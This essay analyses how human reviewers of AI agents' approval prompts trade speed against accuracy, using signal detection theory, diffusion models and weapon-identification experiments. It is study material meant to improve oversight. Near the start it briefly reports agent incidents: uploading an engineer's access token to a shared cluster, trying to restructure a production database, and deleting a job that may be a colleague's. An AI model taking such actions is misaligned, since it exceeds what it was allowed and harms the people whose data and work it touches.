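# Human approval as the last safeguard: how well people tell dangerous actions from harmless ones under time pressure

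## Approval prompts and how to score the people who answer them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It runs commands on a computer, edits files, sends messages or spends money, usually in a long series of steps towards a goal that a person has set. With many agents, the software pauses before certain actions and shows an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or deny the action. The person who answers is the reviewer, who may be a programmer using the agent herself or an employee whose whole job is to monitor it.

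Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. Anthropic's documentation reproduces a prompt titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). The prompt contains a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command, `npm test`, and then the question whether to proceed. The reviewer can give four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews the actions; and no. Three of the four run the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts.

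Most of an agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code runs read-only commands, such as listing a directory, without an approval prompt. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits what the agent can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its usual setting can read and edit files and run commands within its working directory without asking, but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

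For actions that reach a prompt, the reviewer is the last safeguard, because an approved action runs without any further check. In Codex, approval can also remove the sandbox's protection, since the agent is often asking to act outside it. Version control can restore a badly edited source file, but nothing can undo the exposure of a password that the agent has posted on a public site. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard" against the risks of AI. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which the human is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

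### Four outcomes and an approval rate

To score a reviewer, we first have to decide which actions were dangerous. Some cases are easy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, or tried to restructure a live production database. Other cases depend on facts that aren't in the command. In one, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job on the cluster with the most similar name. The same command would do what the user asked if the job was hers, but would destroy a colleague's work if it wasn't.

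Once a standard defines which actions are dangerous, every answer to a prompt has one of four outcomes. The reviewer can deny a dangerous action (a catch), approve a dangerous action (a miss), deny a harmless action (a false alarm) or approve a harmless action (a correct approval). The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that she denies, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that she denies. Prevalence is the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. It depends on the agent, the task and the rules for what triggers a prompt, not on the reviewer.

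An invented example shows how these quantities fit together. A reviewer answers 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous, so the prevalence is 1%. She catches 60% of the dangerous actions and wrongly denies 5% of the harmless ones. On average the counts come out like this:

| | Denied | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All prompts | 55.5 | 944.5 | 1,000 |

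The reviewer approves about 94% of the actions she sees. Of her roughly 55 denials, 6 are correct, or about one in nine, so most of her denials interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these prompts, and a careless one who says yes to everything would approve 100%. Because only ten of the prompts are dangerous, catching all of them rather than none changes the approval rate by just one percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the variation comes from false alarms. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because the careless reviewer is right 99% of the time, while the reviewer in the example, who stops six dangerous actions, is right just under 95% of the time.

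Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 1% of prompts are for dangerous actions, then 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous actions and produce 30 denials, which could cover all ten or none of them. An investigator needs the catch rate to tell these cases apart, and usually has to plant dangerous actions to measure it.

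In Claude Code, a reviewer can attach a comment when denying a command, and the agent then continues with that comment as the reason for the refusal. Some reviewers therefore deny commands they see no danger in, just to steer the agent ("use the other branch"). An analyst who counts every denial of a harmless command in the usage logs as a false alarm will overestimate how often reviewers mistake harmless commands for dangerous ones.

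### Sensitivity and criterion

The catch rate is also flawed as a score, because anyone can raise it by denying more. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous action but makes the agent useless. Signal detection theory, a branch of decision theory that psychologists use for such tasks, addresses this by splitting performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how dangerous an action must look before she denies it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper about language models that check other models' work, uses the same two measures and explains why the split matters in practice. Accuracy can change because a judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious, and these changes have opposite implications for design.

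In the theory, each prompt gives the reviewer an impression of danger, represented by a single number. The impressions from many harmless actions form a bell curve, and those from many dangerous actions form another of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap because some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look harmless. The reviewer sets a cut-off and denies any action whose number is above it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses this version of the model, in which d′ is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve).

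An investigator cannot observe the impressions, but can recover both numbers from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point that has that proportion of the area under a bell curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Proportions under a half give negative values. For example, z(5%) is about −1.645.

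The formulas follow from the picture if the harmless curve is centred at 0, the dangerous curve is centred at d′ and the cut-off is at k. The false alarm rate is the part of the harmless curve above k, so z(false alarm rate) is −k. The catch rate is the part of the dangerous curve above k, so z(catch rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting the first z value from the second gives d′. Half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives c, which equals k − d′/2, the distance from the point midway between the curves to the cut-off. So c is zero for a reviewer who leans neither way, positive for one who leans towards approving and negative for one who leans towards denying.

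For the reviewer in the example, z(60%) is 0.253, so d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and c is about 0.70. She tells dangerous prompts from harmless ones fairly well, but leans markedly towards approving. The table compares her with four other invented reviewers who face the same 1,000 prompts. One has the same d′ but a c of zero, meaning no leaning either way. Another denies prompts at random, but has the same overall approval rate as she does.

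| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approved | Dangerous actions let through | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60% | 5% | 94% | 4 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Same eye, no leaning | 83% | 17% | 82% | about 2 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Denies at random | 5.6% | 5.6% | 94% | about 9 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0 | infinite | – |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | undefined | – |

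The random reviewer approves as often as the first reviewer but cannot tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The more suspicious reviewer misses half as many dangerous actions as the first but raises about 170 false alarms instead of 50. Whether the suspicious reviewer is better than the first depends on how much harm a miss does compared with an interruption, and on how rare dangerous actions are.

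Both numbers need to be interpreted with caution. They assume that the curves have equal width, which may not be true for agents, because their dangerous actions range from obvious to nearly invisible. If the widths differ, the calculated d′ will change when a reviewer becomes stricter, even if their ability to spot danger hasn't changed. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers commonly add a small constant to the counts first. Estimates are also poor when dangerous actions are rare. Six catches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true catch rate from about 31% to 83%, which puts d′ between 1.2 and 2.6 if the false alarm rate is held at 5%. With so few dangerous actions, one person's record over 1,000 prompts is barely enough to tell a mediocre reviewer from a very good one.

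### What a good reviewer needs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for judging human oversight of AI in these terms. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, and they argue that it can't do so unless people reliably detect errors. They therefore propose asking separately what affects people's sensitivity and what affects their response bias, which is another name for the criterion: the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for it. They look for causes in the task, the system and the person. They also apply the scheme to unfair outputs, where an investigator must choose a standard of fairness before counting anything as a miss. The "cancel my job" case also needs a standard, which is what the user really wanted.

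Their argument is conceptual, and its appeal is mainly practical. If a reviewer's sensitivity is low, she probably needs better information, more training or more time. If her sensitivity is fine but her criterion is too lax, more information may not help. But the two numbers don't measure severity. A miss that destroys a scratch file counts the same as one that destroys a production database, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Studies that report a d′ for reviewers of AI agents should also report which dangers the reviewers missed.

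Detection is also only part of what the job takes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can actually change what happens. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, as does any arrangement that ignores her answer by default.
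- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and what her intervention would bring about.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

An approval prompt usually gives the person answering it causal power, since the action waits for her answer. Her epistemic access is much weaker, because a line of text and a short description will not tell her whose job the agent is about to delete. Fitting intentions are also less certain than they seem. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict of roles when the person who oversees a system also relies on it for her own work. A programmer who approves her own agent's commands has this conflict, because she wants both to stop the danger and to finish the task.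 Sterz and colleagues also count time pressure among the inhibitors. A few seconds may be too short to understand the situation, and in the extreme case the chance to intervene passes before she can press anything.

The four conditions are a matter of degree, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much of each is enough, so they are more useful for finding out why a reviewer fails than for measuring how often. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a related choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Measuring the catch rate requires a test, though a checklist can confirm that the screen has a "No" option.

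### Three meanings of "approval fatigue"

Discussions of AI agents often blame reviewers' failures on approval fatigue. Anthropic uses the term for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after clicking "approve" many times. The term describes a result that at least three processes could produce. Habituation is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, so a reviewer hardly notices the fiftieth identical prompt. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer a reviewer keeps watch, even when they are trying. Reviewers may also deliberately stop reading because they decide the check isn't worth the time, which may even be reasonable if the agent has been right for weeks.

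Sterz and colleagues similarly distinguish mind-wandering, which they treat as a failure of self-control, from unwillingness to make the effort, which they treat as a failure of intention. They place "learned carelessness", the drop in care that can follow a long run without bad consequences, on the border between the two.

An investigator can't tell from the scores alone which process is at work. Suppose the reviewer from the example starts to approve every second prompt unread and judges the others as well as before. Her catch rate falls to 30% and her false alarm rate to 2.5%. Her approval rate rises to 97%, her c rises from 0.70 to 1.24, and her d′ drops from 1.90 to 1.44. An investigator who saw only the lower d′ might conclude that she had become worse at recognizing danger and redesign the screen, when the problem is that she leaves half the prompts unread. The timing of the misses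 is more informative, because habituation should grow with the number of similar prompts and the vigilance decrement with time on watch, while a deliberate choice should respond to what the reviewer believes is at stake.

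## What theory predicts about haste and rare dangers

Signal detection theory treats the reviewer's impression of danger the same way whether she looked for half a second or half a minute. To work out how haste affects her judgment, psychologists need a model in which the impression builds up over time, and the standard one is the drift diffusion model.

### How evidence builds up

The idea behind the drift diffusion model predates its use in psychology. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces it to Abraham Wald, Alan Turing and others, who studied choices between two hypotheses when each piece of information takes resources to gather. For example, an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods tests one item at a time, updates the odds that the batch is bad, and stops once they are extreme enough in either direction. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006)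 explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average. The drift diffusion model is the version of this procedure in which evidence arrives continuously.

Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, set the model out for fast choices between two answers. For an approval prompt it would work like this:

1. The reviewer keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. There is a "deny" boundary at +a and an "approve" boundary at −a.
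2. A dangerous action pushes the total up at an average rate v, and a harmless one pushes it down at the same rate. This rate is the drift, and it depends on how good the evidence is.
3. Random noise of size s also moves the total, so it wanders and sometimes heads the wrong way.
4. The first boundary that the total reaches determines the answer, and the time it took to get there is the decision time. Taking in the prompt and pressing the key come on top of that.

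An error happens when noise carries the total to the wrong boundary. Bogacz and colleagues give formulas for how often this happens and how long a decision takes on average. In the notation used here, they are:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

(The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1.) With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the distance to the boundaries has these effects:

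| Distance to each boundary (a) | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |

A reviewer in a hurry moves the boundaries closer together, so she decides on less evidence. Halving a from 1 to 0.5 cuts decision time by about 70% and more than doubles the errors. This speed-accuracy trade-off arises because noise has less time to average out. Ratcliff and McKoon report that a change in the boundaries alone can account for the effect of telling people to be fast rather than accurate.

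Signal detection theory gives the slower of these two reviewers a d′ of about 2.4 and the faster one about 1.2, even though v, the quality of the evidence, is the same for both. So a low d′ doesn't prove that a reviewer is bad at recognizing danger, because she may have stopped looking too early.

The arithmetic is a little different if something outside the reviewer fixes the moment of the answer. She then has to go by whichever side of zero her total is on. After a time T, the totals for dangerous actions average vT and those for harmless ones −vT, both with a standard deviation of s√T. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

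d′ = 2(v/s)√T

so a reviewer who gets a quarter of the time has half the sensitivity. A fixed moment also uses time badly. With v and s at 1, a reviewer who always answers after 0.76 units makes 19% errors, while the one who stops at a boundary and takes 0.76 units on average makes 12%. The second reviewer answers at once when the early evidence happens to be clear and keeps looking when it isn't.

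Heitz describes a rival theory in which hurried people make blind guesses more often, but don't settle for less evidence when they decide carefully. A reviewer who approves every second prompt unread would be doing something similar. The psychologist Richard Swensson tested the theory by having people judge which of two rectangles was longer, with payments that favoured either speed or accuracy. When the comparison was easy, a mixture of guesses and careful answers fitted the data. When it was hard, accuracy still varied with response time after he excluded likely guesses. Guessing therefore can't fully explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy, though it may well contribute when people can dismiss a prompt with one key.

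The pace of the work matters too, even without a deadline. Suppose a person wants as many correct answers per unit of time as possible. If half a unit passes between one answer and the next question, the narrow boundaries (a = 0.5) yield 1.0 correct answers per unit and the wider ones (a = 1) only 0.70. If the gap is five units, the wider boundaries yield more, 0.153 compared with 0.140. According to Heitz, people do become hastier when experimenters shorten the gap, although not everyone responds. A programmer with one slow agent has long gaps between prompts, and one who runs five agents at once has short ones. But maximizing correct answers per unit of time counts them all equally, so it can't be the right goal for a reviewer whose misses do far more harm than her false alarms.

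It is unclear how far these predictions apply to approval prompts. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. Reading a command and thinking through its consequences takes longer and probably involves several stages, so the numbers above illustrate the mechanism but aren't forecasts. I expect the direction of the effect to hold, because the logic of stopping early doesn't depend on the timescale.

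There is modest evidence for that. In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, people turned over as many lettered cards as they liked before deciding which of several known mixtures the cards came from. Their choices roughly matched Wald's procedure, even though the task was slow and abstract.

Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, add two complications. Extreme time pressure can lower the drift itself, so the reviewer stops earlier and also takes in worse evidence while she looks. Early evidence can also point the wrong way. When people have to judge the sentence "a bird is a robin" very quickly, they mostly answer "true" because the two words are strongly associated, and only with more time do they answer "false". A dangerous command labelled "Run the test suite" could mislead a reviewer in the same way if the label registers before the command does, and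 a hurried reviewer would then do worse than chance on such prompts.

### When the prompt lacks the evidence

More time reduces errors only if the reviewer has some evidence to go on. In the "cancel my job" case, nothing in the command shows whose job the agent will delete, so the drift v is close to zero. At v = 0 the error rate is 50% wherever the boundaries are, and the mean decision time is a²/s². A reviewer who doubles her caution, a, then takes four times as long and is no more accurate. Extra caution helps only a little when the evidence is very weak. With v = 0.1, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the decision time from 1.0 to 3.9 units and lowers the error rate only from 45% to 40%.

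In Gaube and colleagues' account, successful error detection also depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, as well as on the overseer's ability. A reviewer can leave the prompt and look up who owns the job, and time then becomes useful again because she is collecting new evidence. A forced pause before the "Yes" button becomes active doesn't help her unless she uses it that way.

### The best criterion for a rare danger

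Rarity raises a different problem, which signal detection theory can handle without a clock. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, and correct answers cost nothing. When a prompt gives her an impression x, she should deny the action if

P(dangerous given x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is dangerous equal the odds before she looked, P(dangerous)/P(harmless), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times likelier the impression x is to come from a dangerous action than from a harmless one. Rearranging the inequality, she should deny when the likelihood ratio is greater than

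β = [P(harmless)/P(dangerous)] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

For two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and d′, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). It equals β at the cut-off k = ln β/d′ + d′/2. Since c is k − d′/2, the best criterion is

c = ln β/d′

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. The optimal β is then 999/100, or about 10, and the optimal c is about 1.53. With this criterion, the reviewer catches about 22% of the dangerous actions and raises false alarms on 1.1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 prompts, she stops 22 of the 100 dangers and wrongly interrupts the agent about 1,100 times. If she set c to zero, removing her bias towards approval, she would catch 77 dangers but raise more than 22,000 false alarms, and the total harm would be two and a half times that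 of approving everything.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column below compares the total loss from the reviewer's mistakes with the loss from approving every action.

| Case (one danger in 1,000) | Best c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Cost against approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, miss costs 100 times as much | 1.53 | 22% | 1.1% | 90% |
| d′ = 1.5, miss costs 1,000 times as much | about 0 | 77% | 23% | 45% |
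| d′ = 3, miss costs 100 times as much | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 35% |
| d′ = 1, miss costs 100 times as much | 2.30 | 3.6% | 0.3% | 99% |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors in β almost cancel, c is near zero, and the best reviewer denies nearly a quarter of all harmless actions. Making dangers ten times as common has practically the same effect as making misses ten times as bad, because β depends only on the product of the two factors. Doubling d′ gives the same catch rate as making misses worse, but with far fewer false alarms.

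The last row shows the combined effect of haste and rarity. Under the square-root rule above, cutting a reviewer's time to a bit less than half lowers d′ from 1.5 to 1. Her best catch rate then drops from 22% to under 4%, and the review prevents about 1% of the loss from approving everything. As d′ approaches zero, the best policy is to approve every prompt if β is above 1 and deny every prompt if it is below 1. A reviewer who approves everything may therefore be doing as well as anyone could with the prompts she gets.

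In the drift diffusion model, a reviewer who expects harmless actions can start her running total of evidence closer to the "approve" boundary. With v, s and a all at 1, starting halfway to that boundary lowers the catch rate from 88% to 64% and the false alarm rate from 12% to 3%. The criterion rises from 0 to about 0.74, while d′ falls only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.2. Approvals also become quicker and denials slower. She can instead count borderline evidence as reassuring, as Ratcliff and McKoon describe, which mainly affects her slowest answers. They note that d′ usually stays the same when experimenters change how common each kind of stimulus is.

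### Whether careful reading is worth the effort

The discussion so far has counted only mistakes, but reading also takes effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. He tests whether following the advice takes less effort than the harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim multiplied by the harm to a victim. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is about one second per user per day, so advice that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does. For phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), he estimated that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. Assuming ten hours lost per victim, he calculated that spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take 164 times as much of users' time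 as the attacks do.

Herley's most extreme case is the browser warning about a faulty certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all the warnings concerned legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates.

The same test applies to approval prompts. Suppose that careful reading takes ten seconds per prompt, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a reader catches 22% of the dangerous actions while a non-reader catches none. Reading 1,000 prompts then takes 2.8 hours and prevents 0.22 misses on average. Ignoring false alarms, reading is worth the time only if a miss does more harm than losing about 13 hours of work. Losing a production database does far more harm than that, but losing a scratch directory doesn't.

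One reply is that the reviewer may not be the person harmed by a miss. Herley's case relies partly on this, since banks refunded most stolen money and users had little to lose. Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm in total as a false alarm, but the reviewer bears only a tenth of that harm and all of the interruption from a false alarm. The best catch rate for her is then 22%, while the best for everyone together is 77%. This doesn't refute Herley on phishing, where he also added up the losses of the whole population and still found the advice too expensive. The reply is much stronger where one approval can destroy other people's work.

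Reviewers may also misjudge how common dangers are, because what usually happens is a poor guide to rare events. Herley thinks users judge this better than security experts, since users respond to what usually happens while experts talk about the worst case. But if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, about 37% of reviewers will meet no dangers in their first 1,000 prompts, and those who approve one may never find out. If the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 comes to believe that dangers are ten times rarer than they are, the criterion that seems best to her rises to 3.07 and her catch rate falls from 22% to 1%. She then notices even fewer dangers, which seems to confirm her belief. Underestimating the harm of a miss tenfold has the same effect on her catch rate.

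Herley concedes that for most attacks nobody has data on how often they succeed. This lack of data weakens the experts' advice, as he intends, but it also weakens his claim that users judge the risks correctly. Certificate warnings may look useless partly because they deter attackers, who, he notes, prefer to go without a certificate rather than risk triggering a warning. His test still seems the right one to apply before blaming reviewers for not reading. The disagreement is over its inputs, and for AI agents, the prevalence of dangerous actions and the harm from missing one vary enormously from one setting to another.

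### What experiments can test

Time pressure should lower accuracy, and therefore the measured d′, even when the screen shows the same evidence. Giving reviewers more time should restore both. Removing the fact that shows whether an action is dangerous from a prompt should also lower d′, but extra time should then make no difference. Making dangers rarer should raise c, the reviewers' cut-off for calling an action dangerous, causing more misses and fewer false alarms but leaving d′ roughly unchanged. If d′ also falls as dangers become rarer, the reviewers have done more than move their cut-off, and they may have stopped reading.

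## Experiments on judging danger against the clock

Most experiments on this question involve guns. People glimpse an object and have a fraction of a second to decide whether it is a weapon. Psychologists designed these tasks to study racial bias after police officers in the United States killed unarmed Black men, including Amadou Diallo, who they thought was armed. The researchers also varied the deadline, so the results show how time pressure affects people's ability to detect danger.

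### Guns and tools in half a second

The psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001, with a response deadline of 500 milliseconds (ms). Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, used it to study what goes wrong when people hurry. In their version, a face appears for 200 ms, then a gun or a hand tool for 100 ms, then a pattern of dots that hides the object. The viewer presses one key for "gun" and another for "tool". Half the faces are Black and half are White, and the face has no bearing on the right answer.

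In the first experiment, 33 students mistook 11% of the tools for guns after a Black face and 9% after a White face. They mistook 6% of the guns for tools after a Black face and 8% after a White face. After each answer, they rated their confidence with no time limit, and the ratings alone were enough to classify 97% of the answers correctly as right or wrong. In the second experiment, another 33 students identified each object twice, first within 500 ms and then at their own pace. Although the object was gone before either answer, they made almost no errors the second time, and the racial pattern in their errors disappeared.

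So the hurried students had mostly seen the right object and pressed the wrong key. Payne and colleagues describe this with a model. On a share D of the trials, the viewer identifies the object and answers correctly. On the rest, she presses "gun" with probability A, whatever the object is. D was 0.77 on the hurried answers and 0.97 on the unhurried ones. On the hurried answers, A was 0.66 after a Black face and 0.52 after a White one. The chance of calling a tool a gun is (1 − D) × A, which for hurried answers is about 15% after a Black face and 12% after a White one. If A stayed the same on the unhurried answers, the chances would be 2.0% and 1.6%. Haste can therefore increase these errors without strengthening the viewer's expectation, because it leaves more trials on which she answers from expectation.

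*Best laid plans* (2002), an earlier experiment by Payne, Alan Lambert and Jacoby, supports this account. Haste increased the effect of stereotypes by making people worse at telling the objects apart. Drawing people's attention to race also made the bias stronger, even when the aim was to avoid bias. Warning reviewers about a misleading cue may therefore not be enough to make them ignore it.

The students could correct their mistakes because the objects were easy to recognize. Payne and colleagues predict a different kind of error when the object is ambiguous, as it might be in poor light. Expectation would then change what the person thinks she has seen, and more time to respond wouldn't fix that. They had not tested this prediction. Both kinds of error could occur with approval prompts. One programmer might click "yes" and at once realize that the command names the wrong directory, while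 another might never notice the directory. A short delay before the command runs could give the first programmer time to cancel it, but it wouldn't help the second.

### A shorter deadline in the shooting game

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues made the task more like a police encounter. A man appears in a photograph of an ordinary scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. The player presses "shoot" if he is armed and "don't shoot" if he isn't. Half the men are armed, and a man's race is unrelated to whether he has a gun. The first group of students had 850 ms to respond and made errors on about 4% of trials. The second group had 630 ms and made errors on about 12%.

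Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, repeated the comparison with police officers and with civilians recruited at Denver Department of Motor Vehicles offices. The table combines the results of both papers, averaged over Black and White targets. Here the catch rate is the share of armed men the players shot, and the false alarm rate is the share of unarmed men they shot. Both rates are approximate because they come from converting the average d′ and c back into percentages.

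| Group | Deadline | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 850 ms | 3.29 | −0.13 | 96% | 6% |
| 39 students | 630 ms | 2.48 | −0.11 | 91% | 13% |
| 124 Denver officers | 850 ms | 3.52 | −0.01 | 96% | 4% |
| 31 Denver officers | 630 ms | 2.27 | −0.10 | 89% | 15% |
| 127 Denver civilians | 850 ms | 3.18 | −0.06 | 95% | 6% |
| 45 Denver civilians | 630 ms | 1.43 | −0.24 | 83% | 32% |

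Sensitivity fell in all three populations, as the theory predicts. With about a quarter less time, officers kept 64% of their d′ and civilians 45%. These drops are larger than the square-root rule predicts from the full deadlines, but people need part of that time to take in the picture and press the button. If that takes 400 ms (a guess), the shorter deadline cuts the time for deciding from 450 to 230 ms, and the rule predicts that people would keep about 71% of their d′. This is only a rough check, partly because people often answered well before the longer deadline.

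Another weakness of the comparison is that different people took part at each deadline, without random assignment. The scores also exclude trials in which people missed the deadline, which made up 17% of trials in the 630 ms test of officers and civilians. If those were mostly the difficult ones, the table understates how much time pressure hurt performance.

The officers' smaller loss suggests that expertise protects against haste, but people who become officers may differ from civilians in other ways. Correll and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of practice by having 58 students play the game twice on each of two days, 48 hours apart. The students' d′ rose between the first and second game on each day, but the first day's gain did not carry over to the second. A quarter of an hour of practice is very little compared with the 72 hours of weapons training that Denver recruits receive.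 Among officers from other departments, those with more training in simulated building searches, where actors attack the trainees, had a somewhat higher d′ (a correlation of 0.20). Classroom, firing-range and video training were not related to d′.

### Why hurried players leaned towards shooting

The negative values of c in the table mean that players leaned towards shooting. Officers and civilians leaned further under the shorter deadline, while the students' average hardly changed. Haste may make people more inclined to shoot, but the game's scoring could also explain the shift.

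In the 2002 game, players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. As Correll and colleagues point out, these points favour shooting. The wrong decision left a player 25 points worse off than the right one if the man was unarmed, and 50 points worse off if he was armed. With equal numbers of armed and unarmed men, the best β is therefore 25/50, or 0.5.

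The best c is ln β/d′, so under the same point scheme, the best leaning gets stronger as d′ falls. For the civilians, the best c went from −0.22 to −0.48, while their actual c went from −0.06 to −0.24. For the officers, the best c went from −0.20 to −0.31, while their actual c went from −0.01 to −0.10. Both groups moved in the direction that earned more points, but neither moved far enough.

The penalties for late answers also made shooting the best choice for a player who was still undecided as time ran out. A player who guessed "shoot" lost 5 points on average, while one who ran out of time lost 10, 20 or 50, depending on the study. In the students' 630 ms game, players lost more points for answering late than for failing to shoot an armed man.

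The players' tendency to shoot probably won't carry over to approval prompts, but the reason for it should. When dangerous commands are rare, a lower d′ shifts the best criterion towards approval. The agent also sits idle until the reviewer answers. A hurried reviewer who can't tell whether a command is dangerous therefore has the same kind of reason to approve as the players had to shoot.

### Expectation in place of evidence

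The target's race changed the students' criterion but not their sensitivity. At 630 ms, d′ was 2.47 for White targets and 2.48 for Black targets, while c was 0.03 for White targets and −0.24 for Black targets. The students shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed White men, and failed to shoot about 7% of the armed Black men and 12% of the armed White men. Expecting more danger from Black men therefore led to more false alarms for Black targets and more misses for White targets.

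At 630 ms, civilians showed this difference but officers did not. At 850 ms, officers were still slower to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed White one. Correll and colleagues infer that expertise helps officers override the expectation in their final decision, even though the expectation still makes the decision harder.

Misleading details in the picture can have an even stronger effect. Under the 630 ms deadline, more than 90% of the students shot one particular unarmed man. He was one of six targets that caused unusually many errors, and Correll and colleagues noticed something potentially misleading in each picture, such as a stripe on a man's shorts that could pass for a gun. They left these targets out of their main analysis, which is reasonable in a study of race. But these are the most worrying cases for a safety check, because hurried people can be wrong about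 a particular item nearly every time while their average accuracy stays high.

A shift in c doesn't show whether the person leaned towards one answer before seeing anything or read the evidence differently once it arrived. The drift diffusion model can separate the first, a shifted starting point, from the second, a changed drift, because it uses response times as well as errors. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) found that race affected the drift in untrained civilians. In police officers it affected only the starting point, and the officers' final decisions showed no racial bias.

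Johnson and colleagues also cite earlier work that checked what the model's quantities mean in this task. Blurring the guns lowered the drift, and giving people longer to respond moved the boundaries further apart, which fits the idea that hurried people stop gathering evidence early. Extra time should therefore help a reviewer who merely starts out expecting a harmless command more than one who interprets each detail of the command as harmless.

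The shooting game leaves out much of a real encounter, and some results change in more realistic tests. In *Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 patrol officers in realistic simulators. The officers showed clear implicit bias against Black suspects, yet they were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, and slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones. Laukenmann, in a dissertation on the weapon identification task, writes that the racial effect in that task replicates reliably but that its mechanism is still disputed. These results make it unsafe to predict officers' behaviour on the street from a button-pressing game. This objection applies less to the finding that a shorter deadline lowers d′, because that finding doesn't depend on the direction in which people's expectations bias them.

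### The dispatcher's description

Police officers usually have some information before they arrive. Using a newspaper database of police shootings, Johnson and colleagues estimate that officers had information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases, and that in 55% it included whether the suspect was armed. A dispatcher's information is more like an approval prompt than a face is, because a reviewer also reads a description of what she is about to judge.

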